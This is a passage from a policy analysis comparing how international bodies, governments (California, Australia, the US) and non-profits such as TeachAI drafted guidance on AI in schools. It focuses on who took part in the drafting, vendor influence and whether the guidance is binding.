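The paper contains nine recommendations. The first two are for governments to provide affordable internet access and good digital learning materials, at school and at home. The third covers teachers' training and their freedom to choose tools, and it clearly reflects the unions' influence. The paper says teachers should decide what form their training takes. Many unions already run courses, and the paper recommends support for those that do not. The fourth recommendation, on wellbeing, is to balance digital and other activities. It includes the principle that teachers should not be expected to sit constantly at a screen analysing data or answering parents. The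 paper also favours limits on pupils' screen time, but acknowledges that the evidence linking heavy use to lower results is inconclusive.

The fifth and sixth recommendations would involve teachers before a product reaches the classroom. The OECD and Education International observe that most tools sold to schools were adapted from software for other industries. They want teachers and students to help design, pilot and evaluate new tools, and researchers to study the results with them. The paper calls dialogue with companies "necessary and desirable" because they have technical skills that many teachers lack. It also argues that companies would benefit, since teachers are more likely to use a tool they helped to design. It asks governments for clear rules to protect teachers from becoming test subjects for unsuitable products.

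This is a sensible division of knowledge, but co-design can serve to gain acceptance for tools as well as to improve them. The paper lists among the benefits of joint programmes that they would help the profession and society accept the tools. A teacher who joins a design team can improve a product, but she is invited on the assumption that there will be one, with little indication of what happens if she concludes that her pupils are better off without it.

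The seventh and eighth recommendations give teachers more power. Under the seventh, employers should negotiate the use of data about teachers with their unions, as part of collective agreements. A classroom system that records how pupils respond to a lesson can also record how well the teacher is performing, and without an agreement the employer might use this in an appraisal. Under the same recommendation, governments would give schools pre-negotiated vendor contracts, so that head teachers do not have to interpret privacy law alone. The eighth covers high-stakes tools, such as those that grade exams. Governments should explain how the algorithms reach their recommendations, and "must" discuss and negotiate the uses with everybody affected. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, this would move teachers from consultation to partnership.

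The ninth recommendation is that people should be able to get help from a human when an automated system goes wrong, and sometimes a human alternative to it. The paper requires a human alternative for high-stakes assessments. However, it considers it impractical for families to opt out individually of tools that a school has chosen, on the grounds that some uses of data help disadvantaged pupils only if everybody is included. Families do less well than teachers, who got bargaining rights over their data. Teachers' representatives co-wrote the paper, but no parents' organisation did.

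### A working group with vendors in it

The European Commission published its first ethical guidelines on AI for educators in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. An expert group wrote them, with help from the consultancy ECORYS and feedback from educators. The second edition, *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data*, came out in March 2026. A working group drafted it under the European Digital Education Hub, a network that the Commission runs. In her foreword, the commissioner Roxana Mînzatu lists the group's members as teachers, school leaders, public authorities, researchers and providers of educational AI, but not parents or students.

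The acknowledgements list twenty members and a steering group of five. Six of these 25 people had also served on the 2022 expert group, which helps to explain the continuity between the editions. The names appear without employers, so readers cannot tell which members worked for vendors. A line or two of affiliations would have shown this, though not which passages those members proposed.

The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), which represents teachers' unions, reports in *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026) that it contributed to the expert group behind these guidelines and three other texts launched on the same day. Its director, Jelmer Evers, gave the guidelines fairly mild praise, calling them a "useful starting point", and asked for sustained support for teachers and a continuing role for unions.

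The guidelines rest on five ethical considerations: human dignity, fairness, trustworthiness, academic integrity and "justified choice", which means that a school community should make decisions about AI together and be able to give reasons for them. The practical part is a long list of questions, with one column for teachers and another for the school. Teachers ask themselves whether they can detect the tool's mistakes and whether they have discussed AI with their pupils' families. The school asks whether anyone has audited the tool for reliability in the school's own context, whether the vendor has supplied clear documentation, and whether parents can opt out "when appropriate". The OECD and Education International, by contrast, thought opting out impractical.

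Good questions can change a purchasing decision, especially if the vendor is present, but many of those in the guidelines are very hard to answer. A rural primary school, for example, cannot test whether a reading tutor works equally well for different groups of children. The guidelines also attach no consequence to a bad answer. The European Commission recognises that developers assessed whether software was suitable when they built it for a particular educational purpose, and that with general-purpose AI this job is moving to teachers. Mînzatu writes that teachers are well placed to act as "ethical guardians", a role close to that of the "ethical gatekeepers" that *The ex-machination of teacher education* criticised in other intergovernmental texts.

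The Commission asks questions instead of giving orders partly because the EU's treaties forbid it to harmonise national education laws. It has more power over products, so the guidelines explain the EU AI Act, which places duties on vendors and schools for uses such as admissions and grading. The guidelines are non-binding and disclaim any role in enforcing the Act.

### Two accounts of AI literacy

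The Commission and the OECD also jointly published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025, and planned the final version for 2026. Code.org, a US non-profit whose donors include large technology companies, supported the work. The draft groups the competences pupils should learn under engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it.

No government has to use the framework, but the OECD can influence governments through PISA, its international test that ranks school systems by the performance of their 15-year-olds. The 2029 round will include media and AI literacy, and the framework informs that assessment. A school system may therefore be ranked on the framework's contents even if its ministry ignores the framework.

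The Council of Europe wrote its own guidance on AI literacy through a more formal procedure. Its steering committee for education, on which member states sit, approved the text in March 2026 (Council of Europe, *The Steering Committee for Education (CDEDU) approves a landmark framework*, 2026). The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, adopted it as a recommendation to all 46 member governments in September, about three months later than planned. The recommendation contains 22 guiding principles and covers the human and institutional sides of AI as well as the technical one, so a literate pupil would know how to use AI and also understand how it affects privacy or democracy.

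The Council of Europe contrasts this with other frameworks, which in its view mainly concern technical skills. That is a little unfair to the Commission and the OECD, whose draft also covers pupils' ability to judge AI's output and its effects on society. The two texts differ more clearly in their authority. Governments formally approved the Council of Europe's recommendation, although it does not legally bind them, while the Commission and OECD draft is linked to a test.

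### The attempt to write binding law

The Council of Europe has been working towards a legal instrument on AI in education since September 2023, when its education ministers welcomed the idea. *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Education* (Havinga, Holmes and Persson, 2024), a preparatory study for the instrument, examines the effects of AI on learners' rights and on education.

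A policy brief based on that study, the Council of Europe's *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education*, compares three options. Voluntary guidelines and self-regulation are quick and flexible, but nobody can enforce them. National laws can suit local schools, but many products and much of the data cross borders, and companies may choose the most lenient country. A binding international instrument would set common standards, but negotiations would be slow and might meet political resistance. The brief recommends the third option, partly because children in compulsory education cannot meaningfully opt out of the software their school uses. If this argument is right, it counts against the other three organisations' texts as well as against company codes of conduct.

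Participants at a working conference on regulation unanimously agreed that regulation was essential. At the next one, in October 2025, policymakers, educators, academics, campaigners and technology companies discussed the instrument itself, and not everybody was persuaded. The Council of Europe's *Key takeaways* records the objection that better implementation of existing law, including the AI Act and the GDPR, would already address many of the risks. This objection is serious because the few officials who have to apply the existing laws would also have to apply a new instrument. However, general laws on data and product safety barely cover whether a tool teaches badly or takes decisions away from teachers, two problems on the Council of Europe's list. Council member states outside the EU are also not bound by EU law, though they may choose to adopt similar rules.

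A committee of experts now does the drafting. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fifteen representatives of member states have one vote each. UNESCO, the OECD and the EU may attend without voting, and civil society organisations can apply to be non-voting observers. Vendors have no category of their own. The committee meets twice a year for two days at a time, with an annual meeting budget of €57,000 and the equivalent of one full-time member of staff.

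The group's fifteen members meet for only four days a year, so they cannot write a treaty by themselves. The principal drafter is Mark Leiser, a law professor in Latvia, according to Riga Graduate School of Law's *RGSL experts contribute to Council of Europe work on regulating AI*. He will prepare the legal analysis, the draft and the explanatory documents, and the governments will decide what to do with them.

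As of early December 2026, no binding instrument exists. The committee first met in January, with a deadline of 31 December 2026 for its proposal. In March, the steering committee approved a new work plan, and the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (2026) gives November 2027 as the expected date for final outputs. The form of the instrument is also undecided. If governments choose a treaty, they will have to ratify it, which may take years. The education instrument would apply the Council of Europe's general treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, to schools. The Council of Europe (2026) lists 21 signatories to that convention, including every member of the G7, but only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force.

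Meanwhile, at a conference in Podgorica on 3 and 4 December 2026, the ministers adopted a resolution on supporting educators in the digital age, which sets their priorities for 2027 to 2030. The Council of Europe's *Empowering educators for a democratic Europe in the digital age* (2026) announced talks there between ministers and two European student organisations. Teachers' unions had a larger part, since the resolution builds on a white paper that their federation, ETUCE, wrote with the Council of Europe and University College London's Institute of Education (ETUCE, 2026). However, unions can at most observe on the committee preparing the legal instrument.

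### Who has to do the work

The four texts divide the work very differently. The Council of Europe's row describes the proposals in its policy brief and Riga's account of the project, and it may change.

| Text | Governments | Vendors | Schools and teachers | Pupils and parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO guidance | Regulate data and copyright, consider a minimum age | Act ethically, prevent disinformation and hate speech | Validate tools | Under-13s may have to wait |
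| OECD and Education International | Provide access, negotiate high-stakes uses | Design tools with teachers | Use tools critically, help to research them | Pupils help with design; both can get human help |
| European Commission guidelines | Little directly | Build in ethical principles, answer schools' questions | Work through the guiding questions | Raise concerns, disclose use of AI in schoolwork |
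| Council of Europe proposals | Turn the instrument into national rules, set purchasing standards | Disclose data sources and algorithms, accept audits | Answer for harm from misuse | Rights to privacy and protection, a say for parents |

Only the Council of Europe's text would impose new legal duties on vendors. The other organisations can appeal to vendors or ask governments and schools to pressure them.

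### Whether governments borrowed from these texts

It is hard to show that a government took a rule from international guidance. A ministry that sets a minimum age of 13 might have taken it from UNESCO, OpenAI's terms of service or US privacy law, and its text would look the same in each case. A national document would provide good evidence if it cited an international one for a particular rule or copied its wording.

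The available evidence shows official interest in international guidance, but not that governments have put it into their own rules. The Maltese regulator's website summarises UNESCO's guidance for a national audience, which shows that an official body found it useful, but Malta could do this without changing any school rules. EU governments have at least promised to look at the shared texts. In May 2026 the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, called for an ethical and human-centred approach to AI in education that keeps teachers central to learning. The Council's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) announced further conclusions in November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026), these urge member states to use existing EU frameworks and guidelines when they revise curricula. The ministers were asking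 one another to use these texts, which doesn't show that they had already done so. Ministries can also copy from non-governmental sources, such as the TeachAI toolkit.

International organisations borrow from one another. A Council of Europe paper on the need for regulation cites UNESCO's work on generative AI and the Commission's ethics guidelines as frameworks for using the technology. The organisations also share experts. Holmes co-wrote both UNESCO's guidance and the Council of Europe's preparatory study. Lidija Kralj served on the Commission's 2022 expert group and its 2026 steering group, and co-wrote a Council of Europe survey of member states in between. Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, an OECD analyst, also sat on the 2022 group.

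This is not improper, since few people know both AI and school policy well. But a ministry that finds "human oversight" in four international documents should not treat it as four independent judgements. Anything this small group overlooked could also be missing from all four documents and from every national text based on them.

### Poor countries and powerful companies

A ready-made draft can save a poor country's ministry time, but the ministry still has to put it into practice. When UNESCO announced its guidance, it acknowledged that generative AI was worsening digital divides, Business Insider Bangladesh reported. Yet a data protection law modelled on the GDPR needs a regulator with lawyers and technicians, and a ministry that cannot supply textbooks is unlikely to get such a regulator soon.

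The OECD and Education International suggest some cheaper measures, such as lending devices, making educational websites free to use on mobile phones and building tools that work on a weak connection. They also argue that uneven access should not by itself stop a country from using AI where it can. This is reasonable if the country is connecting its remaining schools quickly, but where progress is slow, richer schools could benefit for years before the others start.

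The Commission wrote its guidelines for Europe, and they may work less well elsewhere. European schools that ask a vendor how it uses pupils' data can cite the GDPR, so the vendor has to take them seriously. A ministry elsewhere could easily translate the same questions, but its schools would have no comparable right to an answer. The UN's special rapporteur on the right to education, Farida Shaheed, told the General Assembly in October 2024 that states need to regulate AI in education on human rights grounds. The Right to Education Initiative notes that she also saw particular promise in AI for people with disabilities and learners in remote areas. Those learners often live in countries whose governments have little power over foreign vendors.

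The organisations disagree about how closely to work with companies. The Council of Europe complains in its brief that commercial interests frequently dictate how AI tools are designed and used in education, but it also wants technology companies to share in governing them. In 2026 it signed a general cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The Commission included vendors in the drafting. Companies could object that they have no vote on the Council of Europe's committee, even though the committee's proposal may require them to open their products to auditors. Parents have no vote either, and unlike companies, they have no products to sell to the governments on the committee.

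### Influence without authority

An international organisation can do more by changing what a government is able to do than by publishing another list of principles, since schools already have plenty. The OECD and Education International gave unions a text that supports bargaining over teachers' data, and ministers already have it. A union can cite this text in negotiations in its own country, where the employer would have to explain why it disagrees.

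The Council of Europe's committee is also drafting a European reference framework for evaluating educational technology. The policy brief finds no large-scale, independent evaluation of AI's safety or effectiveness in education, and both UNESCO and the Commission leave schools to check tools that they mostly cannot test. A shared standard would need independent testers and money to pay them, and the committee's budget provides neither. With both, a small ministry could reject an unsafe product without hiring its own engineers.

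## How have governments brought teachers, students and companies into the drafting?

Governments are closer to schools than any international organisation, and many can make schools follow the rules they write. Members of a government's drafting group should therefore have more influence than members of one at UNESCO or the OECD, though how much more depends on whether they write the text or only comment on a draft by officials. California went unusually far in specifying by law who should take part, but its experience shows that this does little to settle how much influence participants have.

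### California put the membership into law

California's *Senate Bill No. 1288*, approved by Governor Gavin Newsom on 28 September 2024, required the state superintendent of public instruction to convene a working group on AI in public schools. The superintendent is the elected head of the California Department of Education. The law names seven categories of member: schoolteachers, other school staff such as aides and clerks, school administrators, district or county administrators, university and community college faculty, people from industry, and students. Current teachers who know about the use of AI in education must hold at least half the seats.

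The statute also required the group to develop guidance by 1 January 2026 and a model policy by 1 July 2026. The group must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, after which it dissolves. The report, the most unusual of these tasks, has to cover which AI products schools use, what they typically cost, who owns them and whether anyone can access the source code. It also has to assess how far educators took part in the decision to use AI. A district negotiating with a vendor would probably find this information more useful than another list of principles.

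Parents and media organisations have no membership category in the group, though many of the teachers are presumably parents too. The law requires the group to hold at least three public meetings to hear from pupils, families and others, but it ties their feedback only to the assessment of how schools use AI. It does not oblige anybody to consult them on the guidance or the model policy.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1288 (Becker)* (2024) lists the bill's sponsors, the outside parties that promoted it, as the superintendent, Tony Thurmond, and GenUp, a student-led campaign group. School employees' unions and TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, also supported the bill. Nobody registered opposition, and the state Senate passed it 38 to 0. The Assembly committee added the requirement that the group include members with expertise in AI. It also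 wanted the group to be "neutral in its approach" and not to discount new technologies immediately.

One reason for this harmony may be that the bill threatened nobody. It called for advice on the "safe and effective use" of AI. The group's list had no separate item on whether young children should use AI at all, although members could raise that question under unacceptable uses.

### Who got the fifty seats

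The California Department of Education's *Public Schools* page lists 50 members, nearly all with a single affiliation.

| Affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Schools, school districts and charter schools | 35 |
| Universities and community colleges | 4 |
| County education bodies | 3 |
| Teachers' unions | 3 |
| Non-profits | 3 |
| Companies | 2 |

The two companies are TadHealth and Mastery Coding. No large AI developer has a seat, and neither does Adobe, whose image generator embarrassed the Los Angeles schools in December 2025. Vendors are therefore less likely to capture the group through its membership than if they filled the committee. But the group also has few people who can explain firsthand how a large language model behaves or what its maker plans to change.

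Companies had other ways to reach the members. According to the California Department of Education's *August 2025 AI in Education Meeting Agenda* (2025), the first meeting opened with a panel of "Industry Representatives", whom the agenda does not name, on the current and future state of AI in education. Speaking first to a new committee gives the speakers modest but useful influence, because they can describe the future that the rules are supposed to fit.

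The list does not give members' jobs, so a person listed with a high school could be a teacher, a principal or a pupil. When the group first met, the department announced in *State Superintendent Thurmond Convenes Statewide AI in Education Workgroup for Public Schools* (2025) that at least half the members were classroom teachers and that students were included. If the 25 teachers needed to make up at least half the group all came from schools, districts and unions, 13 seats in those rows would remain for pupils, other staff and administrators. That is possible, but the public cannot confirm it from the list. Privacy is a good reason not to label the pupils, but it hardly applies to the teachers.

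The law lets the superintendent choose the individual members and gives unions and student bodies no right to nominate anyone. Most of the teachers in the group therefore represent other teachers only by being similar to them, and even that similarity is doubtful. The legislature required teachers with knowledge of AI in education, which probably tilted the group towards the enthusiasts whom Selwyn described to British MPs as a noisy minority. The first agenda gave members three minutes each to share insights from putting AI tools into practice, so a teacher who had decided against using them would have had less to present.

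### Less than fifteen minutes each

The group first met on 29 August 2025, eleven months after the governor's signature. It had four months left to produce the guidance and met only twice in that time, for less than twelve hours in total. Even if only members had spoken and there had been no breaks, an equal share of that time would have been less than fifteen minutes each.

The group apparently did not draft the guidance itself, as it was too large to do so in two days. The October 2025 agenda includes a review of "Draft Updated Guidance", so somebody had prepared a text between the meetings. The department's staff presumably wrote it, as an update to guidance that California had first issued in 2023. Thurmond announced the finished version on 9 January 2026.

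The model policy got more attention. Members previewed sample policies in October and reviewed a draft in February 2026 and again in April. The department posted the policy on 25 June, a few days before the deadline.

All the meetings were subject to California's open-meeting law, the Bagley-Keene Act, and anyone could join remotely and comment for one minute. But the department's page about the group has only agendas and a list of members, with no minutes, votes or statements of dissent. Members may well have disagreed, but a parent who missed a meeting cannot find out who objected to what, or why the text changed between February and June. In Schmidt's terms, California did well on one part of throughput, the openness of the meetings, and poorly on another, whether people can trace a decision afterwards.

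### What the model policy contains

The California Department of Education's *Model Policy* consists of 26 principles, with blanks where a school district or charter school can insert its name.

The second principle limits AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The Assembly committee noted that detectors had identified the US Constitution as AI-written. A school should not punish a pupil or lower a grade on a detector's result alone. The teacher has to look at the pupil's engagement, set an alternative assessment or find documented evidence of authorship. Pupils and parents should also receive clear criteria for rebutting an accusation. These criteria may help pupils most, because a pupil who kept her drafts would know in advance that they counted as evidence.

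Under California's policy, teachers decide when pupils may use AI on an assignment, and only teachers can determine final grades. They also take on duties, such as telling their classes when they use AI themselves. The Ohio English teacher in the earlier example could have pasted her pupils' drafts into her own AI account. The policy would discourage this because it keeps personal AI accounts away from student work.

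The policy gives parents a larger role than the membership did. They can request a human review of any AI output that informs a decision about their child. The policy also calls for their informed consent every year before a school uses AI tools that interact with pupils autonomously. In January, critics had complained to CalMatters that the department's guidance gave families no way to opt out. The consent requirement comes close to resolving that complaint, although nothing published shows that the complaint led to it. The policy does not specify what a school should offer a child whose parents refuse, whereas Florida's regulation requires a comparable exercise without AI.

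The terms for vendors are fairly demanding:

- Contracts should include audit rights, notice of data breaches, deletion of data when the contract ends, and accountability for unauthorised use.
- Vendors should not use student data for advertising or to train "public" AI models.
- Approved software has to include monitoring that can detect signs of risk to a pupil's well-being.
- Districts should evaluate every tool before deployment for educational value, privacy, bias and other matters.

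Some of these terms would be hard to apply. The monitoring requirement covers all approved AI software, so a program that generates fractions exercises would apparently need to monitor students for signs of distress. This could help identify a child in trouble, but it would also increase surveillance of everyone else and favour vendors that already sell monitoring. Without minutes, nobody outside the group can tell whether a counsellor, a parent or a company asked for the requirement.

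Evaluation before deployment might not have prevented the Los Angeles incident either. CalMatters reported that Adobe had only recently added the AI to its software, so a district could have examined the program carefully, approved it and then received an image generator in an update. The policy calls for regular reviews of AI use, but its list of contract terms does not require vendors to announce new AI features. Julie Flapan, who directs a computer science equity project at UCLA, told CalMatters that the earlier guidance urged schools to vet tools without detailing how. The model policy is more specific about what to look for, but still doesn't explain how a small district could test for it.

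The drafting is also loose in places. The third principle requires "notification and consent" whenever somebody uses AI for grading or feedback, but doesn't specify whose consent. The eighteenth only expects teachers to inform students, so a teacher who grades essays with AI can't tell whether consent is needed. Most of the principles use the word "should", so a school board that adopted the text word for word would still leave its staff considerable room to depart from it.

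### Whose policy it is, and who has to follow it

The statute assigned the working group to develop the model policy. In the published version, the department says that it developed the policy itself, "with input from" various stakeholders, including the group. But the superintendent's letter to schools, *Release of Model Policy* (Thurmond, 2026), credits the group's "collaborative work". The introduction to the January guidance likewise describes it as the department's work with the group's input, while *Release of California Artificial Intelligence in Education Guidance* (Thurmond, 2026) again credits the group.

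The two descriptions put the group on different rungs of Arnstein's ladder, though this may just be careless wording. If the members developed the text, the teachers among them had something like partnership. If staff wrote it and the members gave input, the fifty members were advisers, and the department could keep or discard what they said. The agendas fit the second description better, since members repeatedly met to "review" a draft. The ambiguity is convenient for the department, which can cite the group to show that teachers support the policy and still change the text.

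The department also states that compliance with the policy "is not mandatory", citing a section of the state Education Code on the status of its guidance. So the policy was going to be non-binding before the group even met. The legislature could have required districts to adopt a policy, as Ohio's did, but SB 1288 only requires the department to post the text online.

A voluntary text can still be useful to districts that lack time to write their own, and research by PACE, a California education policy centre, suggests that many lack it. PACE interviewed people in the state's districts and found that individuals' use of AI often outpaced coordinated policy and support. It recommends sustained professional learning in which teachers examine the effects of AI together and inform their district's guidance. That would involve far more teachers than a state committee can, but it needs funding,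 which a template does not provide.

The group's report to the legislature may matter more than its policy. The group's members seem to have been more directly involved in writing the report, since the June 2026 agenda sets aside time for "Legislative Report Drafting", and in July they discussed priorities and recommendations. The law lets the report include recommendations, so the group could ask legislators for the legal force that its policy lacks. On 17 November, the California Department of Education's *AI Legislative Report* (2026) page still listed the report as unavailable and due in December.

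### What the participants did next

Several organisations that supported the working group, or sent members to it, also looked for stronger rules elsewhere.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1159, which prohibits technology companies from using student data to train or develop AI models. Echelman (2026), in *Tech companies are selling kids’ data*, reports that it takes effect in 2027, extends existing protections to college students and covers more companies than before. The model policy calls for districts to obtain a narrower promise, about "public" models, in each contract. Teachers' unions supported both SB 1288 and the new law, while TechNet supported SB 1288 but opposed the new law. TechNet did not explain its opposition to Echelman, and it may have objected to details of the bill. Still, its positions would make sense if companies find it easier to support an advisory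 committee than a law that restricts them.

Los Angeles Unified, which had backed SB 1288, chose tighter restrictions than those in the model policy. In *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in early September that Los Angeles and New York City had announced new restrictions in the same week, when the California policy had been online for about ten weeks. The department encourages local changes, so Los Angeles was free to do this, but a model policy has limited influence if the state's largest district sets it aside so quickly.

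The California Federation of Teachers (CFT), which had supported SB 1288 and had two members on the group, went further. In November it asked Newsom for a three-year pause on AI in classrooms from kindergarten to eighth grade, according to 商傳媒's *加州教師工會籲公立國中小暫停導入 AI 三年* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The union's president, Jeff Freitas, repeated the call on 2 December in CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026). He wants the pause to last until the state passes a law that gives educators agency and training, protects privacy and prevents AI from replacing teachers.

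Freitas's demands overlap with the model policy, which also covers training, privacy and the central role of teachers, so the working group did not simply fail. He also wants legal force, which the group could not give. But giving teachers seats did not settle the argument with their unions. The CFT took part for a year and then asked the governor to stop what the group had been writing rules for.

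### Australia's governments wrote for themselves

Australia gave the drafting to officials. In 2023 the federal, state and territory education ministers set up a National AI in Schools Taskforce. Its members represented every government, the public, Catholic and independent school sectors, and the national education agencies. The taskforce consulted on a draft in the middle of the year. The ministers approved the *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* in October, and schools could use it from the start of the 2024 school year.

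The framework sets out familiar principles on teaching and learning, well-being, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. Teachers, pupils and companies could comment on it, but no rule reserved any seats for them. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and California's process seems to give them a larger role.

The Australian method has a practical advantage, however, because the participants came from the bodies that run schools. A state official who agreed to a sentence about student data worked for a department that could put it into the rules for its own schools, whereas a Californian teacher who agreed to a similar sentence worked for a district that had made no commitment. The Australian framework is not law, and state governments can apply it in different ways, but they have little basis for objecting that outsiders imposed it.

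The ministers also gave A$1 million to Education Services Australia, a company they own, to set out what schools should expect of generative AI products, a task California left to its districts. A vendor has more reason to respond to one national body than to a single school.

Australia's framework provides for a review every twelve months, and the taskforce carried out the first in 2024. California's working group dissolves when it delivers its report, and SB 1288 has no procedure for updating the model policy, although the policy itself asks districts to revise their AI strategies at least every two years. Because AI changes so fast, a standing taskforce of officials may serve teachers better than a temporary committee with a teacher majority.

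### The US guide for developers

The U.S. Department of Education's *Designing for Education with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a guide for developers of AI products for schools. It responded to President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave the department a year to produce resources on AI in consultation with stakeholders "as appropriate".

Digital Promise, an education non-profit, supported the work under contract. The guide names eight "contributing members of the developer community". Five came from companies, including GoGuardian and Carnegie Learning, and one from Khan Academy, a non-profit that makes an AI tutor. The other two came from a university and from the EDSAFE AI Alliance. The department also held public listening sessions with students, parents, educators and developers. It then held several more with the smaller panel of developers, so it heard from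 vendors more often and in more depth.

This can be defended, because a guide for developers has to make sense to developers, and it contained no new requirements that they could have weakened. The published text is also less flattering to companies than one might expect from the panel. K-12 Dive, a trade publication, reported that the guide's list of risks began with a "race to release", and that the department considered it "neither practical nor fair" to ask educators to check every AI output. This is a stronger position than the European Commission's, whose guidelines leave teachers with a long list of checks. The guide also quotes an assistant superintendent from Lynwood, California, who would like to buy a generative AI product but had found none he was ready to adopt.

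The five recommendations ask developers to design for teaching and learning, provide evidence that their products work, protect civil rights, ensure safety, and be transparent enough to earn trust. Each comes with discussion questions for product teams, but a company would face no penalty for skipping them. The guide could only have worked if schools had refused to buy from companies that ignored it, and the department did not ask schools to do that.

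### What replaced it

The guide was federal policy only briefly. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In March the Education Department laid off the staff of its Office of Educational Technology, which had produced the guide. The guide was not binding, so the new administration had no rule to repeal. Developers can still read it, but no federal office is left to update it or ask whether they follow it.

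Trump's policy began with an executive order of April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. It set up a White House task force of federal officials, announced a national AI competition for students, and called for partnerships with AI companies, universities and non-profits to create teaching materials on AI. By the end of June, more than 60 companies and other organisations had signed a White House pledge to give schools resources such as technology, funding and training. In July the Education Department wrote to schools and states that they could spend existing federal grants on responsible uses of AI, such as tutoring and teaching materials.

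Under Biden, the department asked companies for advice on a text about how they should behave, whereas the Trump administration asks them to supply schools with products, training and lessons. Many teachers need such materials, and a federal government that cannot dictate the curriculum may reasonably concentrate on providing them. But a company that writes a lesson about AI has little reason to include the case against using its product, and the new policy makes no other group responsible for adding it.

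### Who chose, who decided and what changed

| | California | Australia | US guide of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | The superintendent, within categories set by law | Governments, school sectors and national agencies | The Education Department, which drew its panel from developers at earlier sessions |
| Who controlled the final text | The state education department | The education ministers | The Education Department |
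| Who could apply it to schools | Each district | Each state, territory or school sector | Nobody |
| Provision for revision | None for the model policy | Yearly review | None since the responsible office lost its staff |

The effect of participation is harder to establish. California's policy protects teachers' discretion and their control over grades, as one would expect from a group made up mostly of teachers. But the legislature had already declared that AI should not replace educators, and the department might have written the same principles without the group. To show that the members made a difference, the department would have to publish its first and final drafts and explain the changes.

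Participants' influence on a government's text is best documented in the US guide, where it came from the companies the text was meant to guide. The department had recommended in 2023 that the sector strengthen trust in AI. It reports that developers at the listening sessions took this up as a "call to action", and it then made shared responsibility for trust the guide's key message. Parents and students might have chosen a different theme, such as proof that the products work, which the guide also requests.

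California's fifty-member working group can still have a larger effect than its model policy has had, if its report recommends binding rules and legislators pass them. Los Angeles and the CFT have meanwhile given legislators a more drastic option to consider.

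## What have companies, non-profits and media organisations written together?

Companies and non-profits can publish guidance much faster than a government, and they can invite anyone they like to help write it. But they cannot make schools follow it, so their guidance matters only if school authorities copy it or vendors choose to comply.

### TeachAI's toolkit

Five organisations lead TeachAI: Code.org, the testing organisation ETS, the International Society for Technology in Education (ISTE), Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum. According to TeachAI's *Steering Committee* page, Code.org also staffs and runs it.

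TeachAI launched its *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* on 17 October 2023. TeachAI's press release, *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit* (2023), lists five organisations as co-authors: Code.org, the only one that also leads TeachAI; CoSN, an association of school technology officials; Digital Promise, which later worked on the US guide for developers; the European EdTech Alliance, an industry body; and PACE, the Californian research centre. TeachAI's *Toolkit Partners* (2023) lists ten individual authors, none of them as a representative of a school, a union or a parents' group. It also acknowledges several unnamed teachers and school leaders who joined focus groups, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

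The advisory committee is much broader, with more than 100 organisations and individuals. Its members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Adobe, as well as both national teachers' unions and the National Parents Union. California's working group had neither a large AI developer nor a category for parents. But members of TeachAI's advisory committee only give advice and early feedback, while the steering committee sets the strategy.

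This arrangement makes revision easy. For the second edition of TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025), one person drafted the updates, another reviewed them, and the original authors and steering committee commented. The toolkit gives each of its seven principles a set of discussion questions and an example from a real school system. PACE's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2023) lists the ready-made parts, including sample school guidance, additions to existing policies, letters to parents and staff, and a slide deck.

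TeachAI describes its *Sample Guidance* as illustrative and tells schools not to copy its examples verbatim. In *A Guide to AI in Schools* (2025), however, Justin Reich, director of MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, writes that the guide cannot confidently offer sample policies that would bring the benefits of AI while preventing the harms. His view probably reflects the evidence more accurately, but a principal who needs a letter to parents within days will find TeachAI's guidance more useful.

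### Who pays the partners, and who used the toolkit

Several of TeachAI's partners have financial ties to the industry. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all given money to Code.org. Khan Academy built its AI tutor, Khanmigo, on OpenAI's technology and sells it to school districts. The World Economic Forum gets much of its income from member companies. These ties give readers a reason to look for passages in the toolkit that suit donors, though they don't show that a donor changed any sentence of it.

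The clearest candidate is the advice on bans. The 2025 edition of TeachAI's toolkit calls broad bans "a futile effort that widens the digital divide", because pupils with AI at home will go on using it while others cannot. A school that tries to stop its pupils from using AI at all will indeed fail. But the restrictions that New York City and Los Angeles announced in 2026 aim only to limit AI in school, which is achievable. They would widen the divide only if young children gain something from chatbots. TeachAI's view was also common among people with no product to sell. New York's schools chancellor, for example, had renounced the city's first ban five months before the toolkit first appeared.

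Other passages would burden vendors. In the toolkit, TeachAI asks districts whether their contracts require software providers to disclose any AI in their products and get approval for it first. Such a clause, which California's later model policy lacks, might have alerted Los Angeles schools to Adobe's new image generator. But TeachAI only asks the question, so each district has to persuade its vendors to accept the clause.

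Officials who praised the toolkit are easier to find than rules that came from it. At the launch, the superintendent of Los Angeles schools called it "a valuable resource", North Dakota's superintendent said it would inform the state's approach, and the head of Ceibal, Uruguay's agency for technology in education, also endorsed it. TeachAI's list of participating government agencies has education departments from 42 US states and ministries from countries including Chile, Malaysia and Ukraine, but an agency can participate without using the toolkit.

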